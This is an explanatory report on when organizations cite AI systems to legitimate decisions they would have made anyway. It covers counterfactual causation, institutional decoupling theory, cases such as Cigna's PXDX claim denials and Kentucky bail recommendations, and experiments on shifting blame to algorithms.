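# When organizations cite AI to legitimate decisions they would have made anyway

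## What separates a decision AI caused from one it only justified?

Organizations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, who waits in jail for trial, which insurance claims to pay and how many people to employ. They also cite AI when they explain these decisions to applicants, courts and investors. Sometimes the AI system changed the decision. In other cases, managers or officials had already made up their minds, and the system gave them a respectable reason to offer. Such a reason gives the organization legitimacy, meaning that outsiders believe its conduct is proper and reasonable. In these disputes, "AI" can mean anything from a risk score that a clerk could add up on paper to a language model.

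An *AI-caused* decision would have been different without the AI system. An *AI-justified* decision is one that an organization explains by citing AI but would have made anyway. Both definitions rest on a counterfactual, which here means what would have happened if the AI system or its output had been absent or different. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea, starting from the claim that the difference a cause makes must be "a difference from what would have happened without it" (quoted in *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001).

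### One letter, four histories

In a hypothetical case, a city agency that makes small hardship loans sends one applicant this letter: "We have declined your application because our AI system scored it 82 out of 100 for risk of default." The score is real, but the agency could have reached its decision in any of four ways.

- **Persuasion.** The loan officer read the file, thought the applicant a fair risk and meant to approve. Then she saw the 82, looked again at the applicant's irregular income and changed her mind.
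- **Cover.** The officer wanted to refuse from the start but did not dare. Refused applicants complain, and her supervisor had overturned two of her refusals that year. The 82 told her nothing she did not already believe. It did give her something to point to, so she refused.
- **Cost.** The agency's director had long wanted to turn more people down. But every refusal needed a written assessment, which took an officer half a day, and the loans were so small that approving them was cheaper. The new system produces the assessment in seconds, and the agency began to refuse.
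- **Decoration.** The officer decided on Monday to refuse. The score arrived on Wednesday and she pasted it into the letter. Had there been no score, she would have refused all the same.

The decorated letter is the only history in which AI merely justified the refusal. In the other three, the applicant would have got the loan without the system, so AI caused the refusal. Most people will accept this for persuasion, because they expect a score to inform. They may resist it for cover and cost, where nobody learned anything from the score. But the definition doesn't require anyone to learn anything, because a tool can also change a decision by changing its consequences for the person who makes it.

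*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this formally. In a version adapted to the loan office, let R be the officer's loss from refusing a good applicant and A her loss from approving a bad one. To minimize her expected loss, she refuses when she thinks the chance of default is above R/(R + A). If the AI recommends refusal, and she incurs an additional personal penalty P for approving an applicant who then defaults, her threshold drops to R/(R + A + P). With R, A and P all set to 1, she refuses above 50% without the recommendation and above 33% with it. An officer who puts the chance of default at 40% therefore approves without the recommendation and refuses with it, even though her opinion of the applicant is the same.

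McLaughlin and Spiess's penalty applies to the officer who defies the advice, whereas the officer who wanted cover gets relief for following it. If the score halves her loss from a wrongful refusal, her threshold is 0.5/1.5, or 33%, the same as under the penalty.

A recommendation can change decisions without giving the decision-maker a new forecast. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied Kentucky judges who decide whether defendants must post money to leave jail before trial. The judges already had a statistical risk level for each defendant. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation of no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, but officials still calculated risk the same way. Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off, after allowing for judges who had previously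 ignored the risk levels. She argues that judges became more lenient because whoever designed the recommendation would now share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The evidence for this motive is weaker than the evidence for the change in decisions, since some judges may simply have wanted to do as the legislature wished.

The cost history closely resembles a real case at Cigna, an American health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna had refused physician Nick van Terheyden's claim for a $350 vitamin D test as not "medically necessary", in a letter signed by a Cigna doctor. According to internal records, the same doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month, and over two months Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial of this type. The tool behind these denials, PXDX, was a list that matched procedures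 with acceptable diagnoses, and was far simpler than a language model.

The list made it cheaper to deny claims. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created it, told ProPublica that reviewing a cheap claim had cost more than paying it. In 2014 Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the list would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, though nobody had learned anything new about those patients.

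Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and described the system as a way to speed up payment. A federal judge has let part of a proposed class action over PXDX go forward, Courthouse News reported, but the facts remain in dispute. When the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that August, they were still scheduling depositions, and trial was set for November 2027.

Van Terheyden's letter also differs from the invented one in that it gave a medical reason and a doctor's signature. Van Terheyden knew nothing of the list. If ProPublica's account is right, software caused a refusal that Cigna presented as a doctor's judgment. So a count of the decisions that organizations attribute to AI can miss some that AI caused and include some it didn't.

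### Whose decision?

In the cost history, the director wanted more refusals before the agency owned any scoring system. AI therefore didn't cause the director's goal, but it did cause this refusal. People who seem to disagree about AI's influence are often talking about different levels of the same organization.

In Kentucky, the recommendation moved judges toward a policy that legislators had already chosen. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the legislature wanted to cut the cost of the state's jail population, an aim it did not get from a risk score. Just before the law, though, judges were releasing only 32 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. McKay suggests that recommendations may matter most when policymakers want one thing and front-line staff have reasons to do another.

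Changing a tool's recommendations can also make decisions harsher. Albright cites Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations.

*Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023), a theoretical paper, sets out conditions under which an algorithm's recommendations alone can make a biased judge reach the decisions its designer considers ideal. The judge still appears to have the final say and remains accountable for the result. The proof assumes that the algorithm has all the information the judge has, and perhaps more. That is a strong assumption when the decision-maker meets defendants or applicants in person, so complete control is probably rare, but partial control requires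 much weaker assumptions.

### Predictions and recommendations

The Kentucky study depends on the distinction between a *prediction*, which estimates what will happen, and a *recommendation*, which is advice on what to do about it. The loan letter blurs the two. Albright calls the step between them a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", and many recommendations can fit the same prediction.

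The 82 in the letter is the prediction. The recommendation comes from a rule such as "decline above 75", and a person at the agency picked 75. If that person had picked 85, the same applicant would have received the money. The explanation "Because our AI system scored it 82" leaves out the cutoff.

A city that lends to people in trouble has to decide how many bad loans to accept, and data on past borrowers can't settle that because it is a question about values. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that AI systems in government may "provide cover for value choices" that belong in the democratic process, and proposes that agencies identify the value judgments behind their algorithms.

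Separating a tool's prediction from its advice gives two counterfactuals to check, one without the prediction and one with the prediction but without the advice. Kentucky's system before June 2011 was close to the second. A tool's prediction may have no effect on decisions even if its advice has a large one.

### When the score was not the only sufficient reason

Suppose the agency also refuses anyone with unpaid city fines, and our applicant has some. This is a case of *overdetermination*, in which two or more causes, here the score and the fines, are each enough to produce the outcome. Removing just one of them wouldn't change the refusal, so a simple counterfactual test would count neither as a cause, even though the applicant would have received the loan with neither present.

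Lewis set such cases aside because he thought people have no clear judgment about them. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later proposed a looser test, which checks whether each factor would make a difference if the other were absent. The score and the fines both count as causes under that test. This report uses a stricter definition and classifies the refusal as AI-justified, because removing the AI alone would not change it.

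A related puzzle, preemption, is probably more common in offices. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, Suzy broke the bottle, although Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. Similarly, the agency's software might automatically refuse the applicant before the file reaches a human reviewer who would certainly have refused too. "AI-justified" is an awkward label for this case because the software issued the refusal, even though it made no difference to the result. The definition covers only whether AI changed the outcome, not how the outcome came about. That suits someone who wants to know how much AI changes what institutions do, but someone assigning blame may care more about who or what made the decision.

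Asking what would have happened without the AI system requires specifying what would have been there instead. The officer who wanted cover would have approved the loan if she had nothing to cite, but she might well have refused it if she had a consultant's memo advising refusal. So having the score *rather than nothing* caused the refusal, but having the score *rather than a memo* probably did not. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Schaffer, hold that every causal claim contains a comparison of this sort. To show that AI in particular has given officials new power to refuse people, one has to compare the score with the memo, not with having nothing to cite.

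Often a score only changes the odds of a decision. Lewis extended his account to such cases, saying that one event depends causally on another if it would have been much less likely without the other. If an office would refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants without an AI tool and 400 with it, and the tool never prevents a refusal, then AI caused 100 refusals, though it may be impossible to tell which ones. Formal tests can estimate that total far more easily than they can determine whether AI caused a particular refusal.

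### Lies, self-deception and mixed reasons

Whether AI made a difference is a separate question from whether the officer was honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes a reason that favours an act from the reason for which someone acts. In its example, a sugar tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but a corrupt finance minister may introduce it because her husband sells low-sugar drinks. Similarly, a score of 82 may be a good reason to refuse a loan without being the officer's reason.

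If an officer decides on Monday, gets an AI score on Wednesday, and knowingly hides that the score didn't affect her decision, the score is a pretext. The US Supreme Court dealt with a pretext unrelated to AI when the Secretary of Commerce tried to add a citizenship question to the census. According to Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary took steps toward the question a week into his tenure. His staff then tried to get other agencies to request the data, and only afterwards settled on enforcing the Voting Rights Act as the rationale. The Court found that this explanation "was more of a distraction". Much of the evidence was the order of events, as it would be in the officer's case.

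Many officers in her position would not be lying. *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) describes six studies of hiring and college admissions decisions in which people inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, and so appeared unbiased "to both others and themselves". In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants redefined a job's requirements to fit the credentials of a candidate of the gender they wanted. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to the criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

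*What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis before seeing a mock AI recommendation. They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy, and were more likely to accept it, when it agreed with their diagnosis. An officer who reasons this way would have dismissed a score of 12, yet she can sincerely say that the 82 convinced her, so her testimony is weak evidence that the score caused her decision.

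A decision can also have several sincere reasons. The officer may worry about the budget, distrust irregular incomes and take the score seriously, all at the same time. *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) found that people's justifications arose while they were evaluating the candidates, not only strategically after the fact. The law allows mixed reasons. In the census case, according to SCOTUSblog, Chief Justice Roberts accepted that agency decisions ordinarily rest on both "stated and unstated" reasons, and that unstated political considerations alone do not void them. Whether AI caused a mixed decision depends on whether the other reasons would have been enough without the score.

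A dishonest explanation does not settle whether AI caused a decision either. The officer who needed cover misstated her motive in her letter, but she would have approved the loan without the score, so AI caused the refusal.

### Two meanings of "AI washing"

People often call exaggerating AI's role *AI washing*, by analogy with greenwashing. The term has two meanings, and the older one concerns products. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) defines this older sense as exaggerating or falsely advertising the use of AI in products, services or strategies. Its examples include relabelling a rules-based workflow as AI and adding a basic model "that does not change outcomes".

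The newer meaning of "AI washing" concerns layoffs. The research firm Forrester describes it as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation" (quoted in PYMNTS, *AI Layoff News Sparks 'AI Washing' Worries*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that some companies do this (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*).

A company that sells a spreadsheet as machine learning misdescribes its product, but it may not have used AI to justify any decision. A company with excellent AI makes an AI-justified decision if it blames that AI for job cuts that falling sales had made inevitable. The word "future" in Forrester's description raises a further difficulty, because some managers cut jobs in the sincere expectation that AI will soon do the work. Their belief about AI caused those cuts, even though no AI system was in place.

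## Why do organizations adopt tools that do not guide their decisions?

An organization can gain from owning a tool that nobody there consults, according to an explanation sociologists have offered since the 1970s. Outsiders often can't see whether an organization makes good decisions, so they look for the departments, procedures and technology they expect a competent one to have. A lending agency can therefore benefit from buying a risk score even if it lets its officers ignore it.

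### Structure for show

When Meyer and Rowan published *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), most theorists thought formal structure (an organization's chart, written rules and official programs) spread because it was the most efficient way to coordinate complicated work. But researchers who watched organizations closely kept finding that staff broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented. Meyer and Rowan reasoned that if formal structure often fails to control the work, efficiency can't fully explain why organizations have so much of it.

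Meyer and Rowan argued that many of these structures are "rationalized myths". People take it for granted that a practice is the rational way to reach some goal, and organizations adopt it whether or not it works for them. Such a myth may be true. Boxenbaum writes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that these myths begin as solutions to widely perceived problems and become rationalized once people widely believe they are the proper solutions.

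Organizations that conform to accepted practices find it easier to raise money and survive, and those that don't may look negligent. Meyer and Rowan's smallest example is the No Smoking sign, which an organization needs whether or not anyone enforces it. They also count technologies among the myths that organizations conform to. They write that using the accepted techniques for accounting, personnel selection or data processing "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", apart from any gain in efficiency.

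Their example closest to AI is econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data. An econometric forecast can win over investors and customers even if nobody reads, understands or believes it. If the plan then fails, managers can cite the forecast to show that they followed a prudent procedure. A lending agency could use a risk score in both ways, to reassure its funders in advance and to defend an officer after a loan goes bad.

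General rules often fit particular cases badly. A score built on the records of salaried workers may be of little use in judging a street vendor. The agency could refuse to use scores or admit that they are for show, but either way it would lose the approval that scores bring. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations in this position settle on *decoupling*, a gap between their formal rules, tools or stated reasons and what they do. They keep the official structure, let staff work around it, and avoid looking too closely at the results. In Meyer and Rowan's account, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

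They thought this happens more in some organizations than in others. Customers can inspect a car, so a carmaker's procedures have to work. Nobody can inspect a high-school graduate in the same way, so schools depend much more on having the right curriculum and certified teachers. Their paper supports its argument with illustrations. They suggest experiments, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections, but report none.

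### Reports that nobody reads

Martha Feldman and James March applied a similar idea to individual decision-makers in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981). Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarizes and quotes the paper. People who wanted information only to choose well would gather it before deciding and use what they had before asking for more. Feldman and March saw people in organizations do otherwise: "They ask for reports and do not read them."

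The symbolic explanation is that gathering information makes a decision look rational and the decision-maker look competent. On this account, more information makes a decision more credible, even if the information had no influence on it.

But they also gave reasons for unread reports that are unrelated to appearances. The people who collect information are often not the people who use it, and they may care more about volume than relevance. Managers know that others will judge their decisions in hindsight, so they try to anticipate more outcomes than they can think through. Organizations also collect information to monitor their surroundings, and most of it calls for no action. Staff might open a fraud score only when a payment looks odd, so the score goes unread on most days but can still be worth having. Unused output is therefore weak evidence that an organization bought a tool for show.

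### Why organizations end up with the same tools

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same line of work come to resemble one another. They took up the sociologist Max Weber's warning that bureaucracy would become an inescapable "iron cage." According to Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism*, DiMaggio and Powell thought bureaucratization had already been achieved and offered an alternative to Weber's explanation. They described three pressures toward similarity, which Larsen (2021) applies to AI in *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change*.

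Coercive pressure comes mainly from the law, and also from funders that an organization depends on. In 1939, for example, the US Congress required state and local governments to hire on merit for any job that involved administering certain social security funds. Many probably adopted civil service rules to comply.

Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy one another, especially when they are unsure what works. A hospital may buy a triage tool just because most hospitals have one, without regard to results. It may also buy one because patients at a neighboring hospital did better after that hospital began using one, which is ordinary learning.

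Normative pressure comes from professions. Managers who took the same courses and attend the same conferences bring the same methods to different employers. If data science becomes part of normal management education, an agency without a predictive model may look badly run to its new recruits.

### Testing the theory on city halls and boardrooms

In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied when American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced political patronage with hiring on merit. Cities adopted it quickly in states that required it and slowly elsewhere. Where it was not required, a city's characteristics, such as the size of its immigrant population, at first helped predict whether it would adopt the reform, but later they did not. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that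 early adopters were solving local problems, while late adopters made the change because it had become expected of cities.

This conclusion rests on a correlation that faded, and later researchers have found other predictors. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* analyzed 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that state and city characteristics, including a city's size, its share of foreign-born residents and how it held elections, largely determined when and where reform occurred. *Civil Service Adoption in America* points to the political influence of city employees and gives examples of cities where employee groups brought about reform. Workers had an interest in rules that made them harder to fire. Some late adopters may therefore have had practical or political motives that Tolbert and Zucker did not measure. The date of a city's reform also does not show whether its officials then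 hired by merit.

In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-term Incentive Plans* (1994), James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied large American corporations that had adopted plans to tie their chief executive's pay to long-run performance. Many of these companies then made little or no use of the plans. This was more common among late adopters and in companies whose chief executive had more power over the board.

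*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) reports a similar gap at companies that had announced they would buy back their own shares. Some bought few or none. These companies, too, tended to have executives with power over their boards, and they were more likely to have board ties to other companies that had not followed through on buybacks. Share prices alone don't easily explain this pattern, though a company may sensibly stop buying if its shares become expensive.

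For AI, the equivalent test would compare a company's announcements about a tool with records of how often staff opened it and followed its recommendations.

### Two ways for a tool to be empty

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) explains two kinds of decoupling that Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In *policy-practice decoupling*, an organization has a policy that its daily work doesn't follow. In *means-ends decoupling*, staff follow the policy, but it has little connection to its intended goal.

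Suppose the lending agency requires officers to consider a risk score. If officers decide without opening it, they are not following the policy. If they refuse everyone who scores above 75, but the score predicts default no better than a coin toss, they are following the policy without achieving its purpose.

Calling both tools "symbolic" hides a difference in how much AI influences decisions. Officers who never open the score make decisions that AI did not inform, and if their letters cite the score anyway, those refusals will usually be AI-justified. Officers who obey a worthless score make AI-caused decisions. The score does not help the lender meet its goals, but many of the applicants these officers turn away would otherwise have received loans.

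Bromley and Powell think organizations increasingly carry out policies whose benefits nobody can show, a pattern called means-ends decoupling. Demands for transparency have made it risky for organizations to ignore their own policies, because outsiders now treat a gap between policy and practice as a moral failure. Bromley and Powell expect means-ends decoupling mostly where results are hard to measure. If a regulator insists that staff use an AI tool without asking whether it works, officers could start following useless scores that they used to ignore.

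### What the theory predicts for AI

The arguments in these works lead to predictions about who will adopt AI and when adopters will cite or ignore it, though none of the works is about today's AI systems.

Early adopters should tend to have a practical use for the tool. A credit card company, for example, has millions of similar cases and soon learns which customers failed to pay. Once AI becomes a normal part of a well-run organization, adoption should spread to organizations with less use for it, particularly those whose work outsiders find hard to judge.

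Public exposure should also affect whether an organization adopts such tools. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Edelman tracked the personnel practices of 52 American organizations. She found that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s threatened the legitimacy of employers who governed arbitrarily, and that formal grievance procedures for nonunion employees then spread. Her analysis links this process to an organization's closeness to the public sphere and its number of employees. By analogy, a large public hospital should feel pressure to have an AI policy, and perhaps an AI tool, sooner than a small private workshop.

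However, the date of adoption is a weaker clue to an organization's motive for AI than it was for civil service reform. Merit hiring changed little between 1890 and 1930, whereas AI has improved and become cheaper from year to year. An organization that bought it late may have waited for a version that worked.

Organizations that use AI mainly for legitimacy can be expected to cite it mostly to outsiders. The AI's score would appear more often in letters to applicants, annual reports and court filings than in the messages staff exchanged while deciding. Organizations would also cite the score more often after a failure, when managers need to show that they followed a prudent procedure. If staff mention the score as much in internal messages as in the letters, legitimacy becomes a less likely explanation for its use.

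Staff will probably ignore the tool most often where its general rule suits the case badly, where they have professional discretion, and where nobody checks. If such organizations avoid evaluation, as Meyer and Rowan claim, they may also avoid tracking the tool's *override rate*, the share of cases in which a person departs from its recommendation. An organization has a reason to track this rate if it relies on the tool, and a reason not to if it keeps the tool for show. A missing override rate is only weak evidence that a tool is for show, because some organizations are just bad at keeping records.

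An organization's motive for buying a tool doesn't show whether the tool changed its decisions. It may adopt AI purely for legitimacy and then use that legitimacy to make decisions it would not otherwise have risked, as with the loan officer who refused only once she had a score to point to.

### Recent studies of AI in organizations

Two interview studies have looked for decoupling inside technology companies. Both concern AI ethics programs rather than tools that help someone decide a case. These programs are the teams and principles through which companies promise to prevent harm from their products.

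Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly to them but often did not carry out their recommendations. Launching products came first, the benefits of ethics work were hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganizations separated ethics staff from the colleagues they had persuaded. The researchers concluded that policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled. Their evidence comes largely from people whose colleagues had ignored their advice, and who may overrate what it would have achieved. Many of the more than 150 professionals the researchers contacted declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the most secretive companies may be missing.

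Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 US-based professionals and examined separately whether ethics staff had established routine practices and whether those practices changed products. Accusations of "ethics washing" tend to merge these two questions. Staff often established routines through standard documentation, reusable technical tools and formal steps before a product's release. Changing products was much harder because staff had no authority over them. This resembles means-ends decoupling, since the companies did carry out the procedures.

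A third study, *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026), examines the adoption of AI itself through workshops with 15 designers of software interfaces in the United States, Canada and South Korea. Compliance requirements, organizational norms and pressure from the wider industry all shaped whether and how the designers' workplaces took up AI. These influences closely resemble those DiMaggio and Powell list. But the researchers wrote the workshops' hypothetical scenarios to bring out managerial pressure and regulatory constraints, so participants were likely to discuss them. The designers also weighed whether AI saved time and how it affected their skills, which suggests that outside pressure was only one influence on adoption.

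These studies make it plausible that organizations adopt AI, and rules about AI, partly to satisfy outsiders. None of them compares a decision tool's official role with a log of its use, the way Westphal and Zajac compared announced stock buybacks with actual purchases. Ethnographers who have watched court staff sidestep risk scores come closer to such a comparison.

Other papers apply the theory to AI without testing it. Larsen offers a framework for how AI gains acceptance and illustrates it with facial recognition in the United States. Elsayed calls AI washing "symbolic adoption" and says a growing number of organizations engage in it, but does not count cases. These papers supply useful vocabulary but are not evidence of how often organizations adopt AI for show.

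### When a symbolic tool becomes real

The main objection to the theory is that a tool adopted for show may later start to guide decisions. Suppose the lending agency buys its score to impress the city council, and officers ignore it. The agency hires an analyst to maintain the system. To justify her job, she starts a monthly report on how often officers disagree with the score. Supervisors begin to ask about the disagreements, and the council asks for the report too. New officers, who have never worked without the score, assume they should follow it. Within a few years officers are deciding cases by the score, although nobody chose to give it that role.

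Meyer and Rowan only partly support this objection. They wrote that employees who commit themselves to the official picture also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", and they denied that the resulting confidence is fraudulent. But the backstage work they had in mind was informal and often against the rules, and it could keep an organization running while its official tools remained unused.

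Civil service reform gives stronger evidence that formal rules can change daily work. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, studied post offices in more than 2,300 American cities between 1875 and 1905, as the Pendleton Act gradually extended protection from political interference to federal employees. The reform reduced delivery errors and raised productivity, most of all in election years, when it limited the usual turnover of staff. But this case favors the objection, because federal law imposed the reform and anyone can tell whether a letter has arrived. Meyer and Rowan would expect the least decoupling under those conditions. The study shows that a formal reform can change how work is done, but it doesn't trace a reform that began as a formality and gained substance later.

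The effects of a formal change may also differ from what its supporters wanted. Many scholars have thought the chief purpose of municipal civil service reform was to reduce the number of recent immigrants in city jobs. Kuipers and Sahn, in *The Representational Consequences of Municipal Civil Service Reform*, used data on all municipal employees from 1850 to 1940 and found that foreign-born whites, particularly Irish immigrants, instead made substantial gains in local government employment. Cities rarely abolished civil service once they had it, so these effects could build up over decades.

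For AI companies, the interviews support a modest version of the objection. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff could get products changed by presenting problems as matters of regulatory compliance or product quality. Outside scrutiny gave them leverage that the company's own principles had not. But this strategy left out ethical concerns that no regulation covered and that did not affect quality, so the researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics". Ali and colleagues, who use the term "recoupling" for closing the gap between policy and practice, found that it often depended on individuals who took personal risks by raising problems, and that a reorganization could undo their work.

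A tool's role can therefore change while its name, vendor and the wording of the letters stay the same. If the lending agency's officers ignored the tool's score in the first year and followed it in the fourth, the early refusals were AI-justified and many of the later ones were AI-caused. Someone relying on a study of the first year would misjudge why an applicant who received the same letter in the fourth year was refused.

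## Does blaming AI protect an organization or please its investors?

Organizations have little reason to cite AI for decisions they had already made unless they expect to benefit. People might blame them less for harm, or investors might value them more because they seem to be automating. Laboratory experiments test the first possibility fairly directly, but the evidence on investors is much rougher.

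### Shifting blame to another person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play a game for money in groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and player B and 1 each for the two receivers. A could also hand the choice to B, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split. Then one receiver, picked at random, could give up a point to take up to seven points from the other players. The study used the points receivers took from a player to measure how responsible they held that player.

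| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from A | Average points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A handed the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A handed the choice to a die, which chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating the choice to B spared A about 70% of the punishment. When receivers could punish, 56% of As delegated, compared with 17% when they could not. Delegating also earned A the most, an average of 5.93 points, against 4.80 for splitting fairly and 4.73 for splitting unfairly. In other groups that played ten rounds, receivers did not start punishing delegators more, and As delegated more often as they gained experience.

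In a separate version of the game, the die had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. Receivers in that version took 4.64 points from an A who chose unfairly in person, so leaving the choice to the die reduced A's punishment by only about a third, less than leaving it to another person did.

When an organization cites AI to justify a decision it would have made anyway, the AI has no effect on the outcome. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) describes an experiment on a similar situation, in which an intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Players who acted through the intermediary were still punished less than players who acted directly, and the intermediary received some of the blame. This suggests that an AI score might attract blame even if the decision would have been the same without it, though the intermediary in the experiment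 was a person.

Delegating the announcement of a decision can backfire. In an experiment from Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?* (2018), either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told people about an unfair allocation. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more if the spokesperson delivered the news. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision-makers tended to explain why the choice was necessary, and recipients seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to avoid blame.

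### Replacing the person with a machine

In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles, and each then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine someone else's pay. About half could delegate to another participant. The others could delegate to an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

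When the answer turned out wrong, people who had relied on their own work received 8.53 units on average, and those who had delegated to the algorithm received 12.96, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a human made almost no difference (8.26 against 7.29). The researchers conclude that it is easier to avoid punishment by delegating to a machine than to a person. But a significant effect in one group and an insignificant effect in the other do not establish that the groups differ. The two effects are about 3.5 units apart, with a standard error of roughly 2.7 implied by the published figures, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The harm was also an honest mistake on a puzzle, so the result applies better to a lender whose tool wrongly rejects someone than to a director who wanted more refusals all along.

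The public may be less forgiving when it suspects a motive. When the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, fares rose sharply at Lufthansa, its main domestic rival, which blamed its automated booking system. According to an earlier draft by Feier and colleagues (2021), this explanation did little to calm passengers, and the head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". Nobody knows how angry passengers would have been if a manager had raised the fares instead.

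In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied selfish choices made after receiving advice. This is closer to the position of a loan officer who has a recommendation on her screen. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice written by a person or by GPT-4, a language model. A representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points to reduce the decision-makers' earnings.

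These evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish someone who had acted selfishly without advice, 4.35 if a person had recommended the selfish option, and 4.33 if AI had. Advice to be selfish therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a person or AI. Acting selfishly against advice to be generous raised the punishment to 6.12, so a decision-maker who rejects a tool's advice can end up worse off than one who had no tool.

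When asked to divide responsibility, the same evaluators assigned slightly less to an AI adviser than to a human one (36 versus 38 points out of 100 when the decision-maker followed selfish advice). *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference in the same direction. In four studies, about 1,800 participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either another employee or an AI system. The team had made a mistake, in some versions discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't show which of the two was at fault. Participants held the employee more responsible when the partner was AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, even when they imagined being that employee. They seem to have seen the AI as less free to act on its own.

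The researchers used imagined cases and did not preregister their plans. The result is still compatible with the others, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, not with working alone. Together, the experiments suggest that blaming AI protects a decision-maker better than having nothing to blame, but probably no better than blaming a colleague.

Blame also depends on the AI's role. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated the human's blame at 94 and the AI's at 25 when the human had moderate agency, and at 87 and 57 when the human had little. They still blamed the human more in the second case, but by a much smaller margin. A software agent that carries out a task by itself may therefore be easier to blame than a risk score that an officer copies into a letter.

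How people learn of a decision also affects whether blaming AI protects an organization. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes a session of about 40 minutes in which managers rated workers and set their pay. Workers' sense of fairness depended closely on whether the rating matched their own view of their skill when the manager was human, but much less when it was an AI. When a person delivered ratings shaped by the same AI's recommendations, workers reacted as they had to human managers. A second AI manager, which gave even lower ratings and wages, reduced both workers' sense of fairness and their motivation. If these reactions carry over to lending, a letter signed by an officer may give a lender much less protection than an automated notice would.

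Most of these experiments concern individuals, and people may judge an organization differently from its staff. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews earlier work in which people who read about moral violations by AI saw more wrongdoing in the AI but not in the organization, programmers or users behind it. It also cites Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the responsibility. An organization could therefore escape blame while its loan officer is blamed more. People can also assign financial liability differently from moral blame. In one study the paper cites, respondents held both the developers and the users of a harmful machine responsible, but expected the developers to pay more.

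### An AI score or a consultant's memo

Managers had ways to share blame for unpopular decisions long before AI. Bartling and Fischbacher mention management consultants, whose advice often leads to such decisions, and firms that supply temporary executives to companies in trouble. One such firm advertised that permanent leaders could then take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings" toward their predecessor. The researchers offer these as illustrations and collected no data on consulting.

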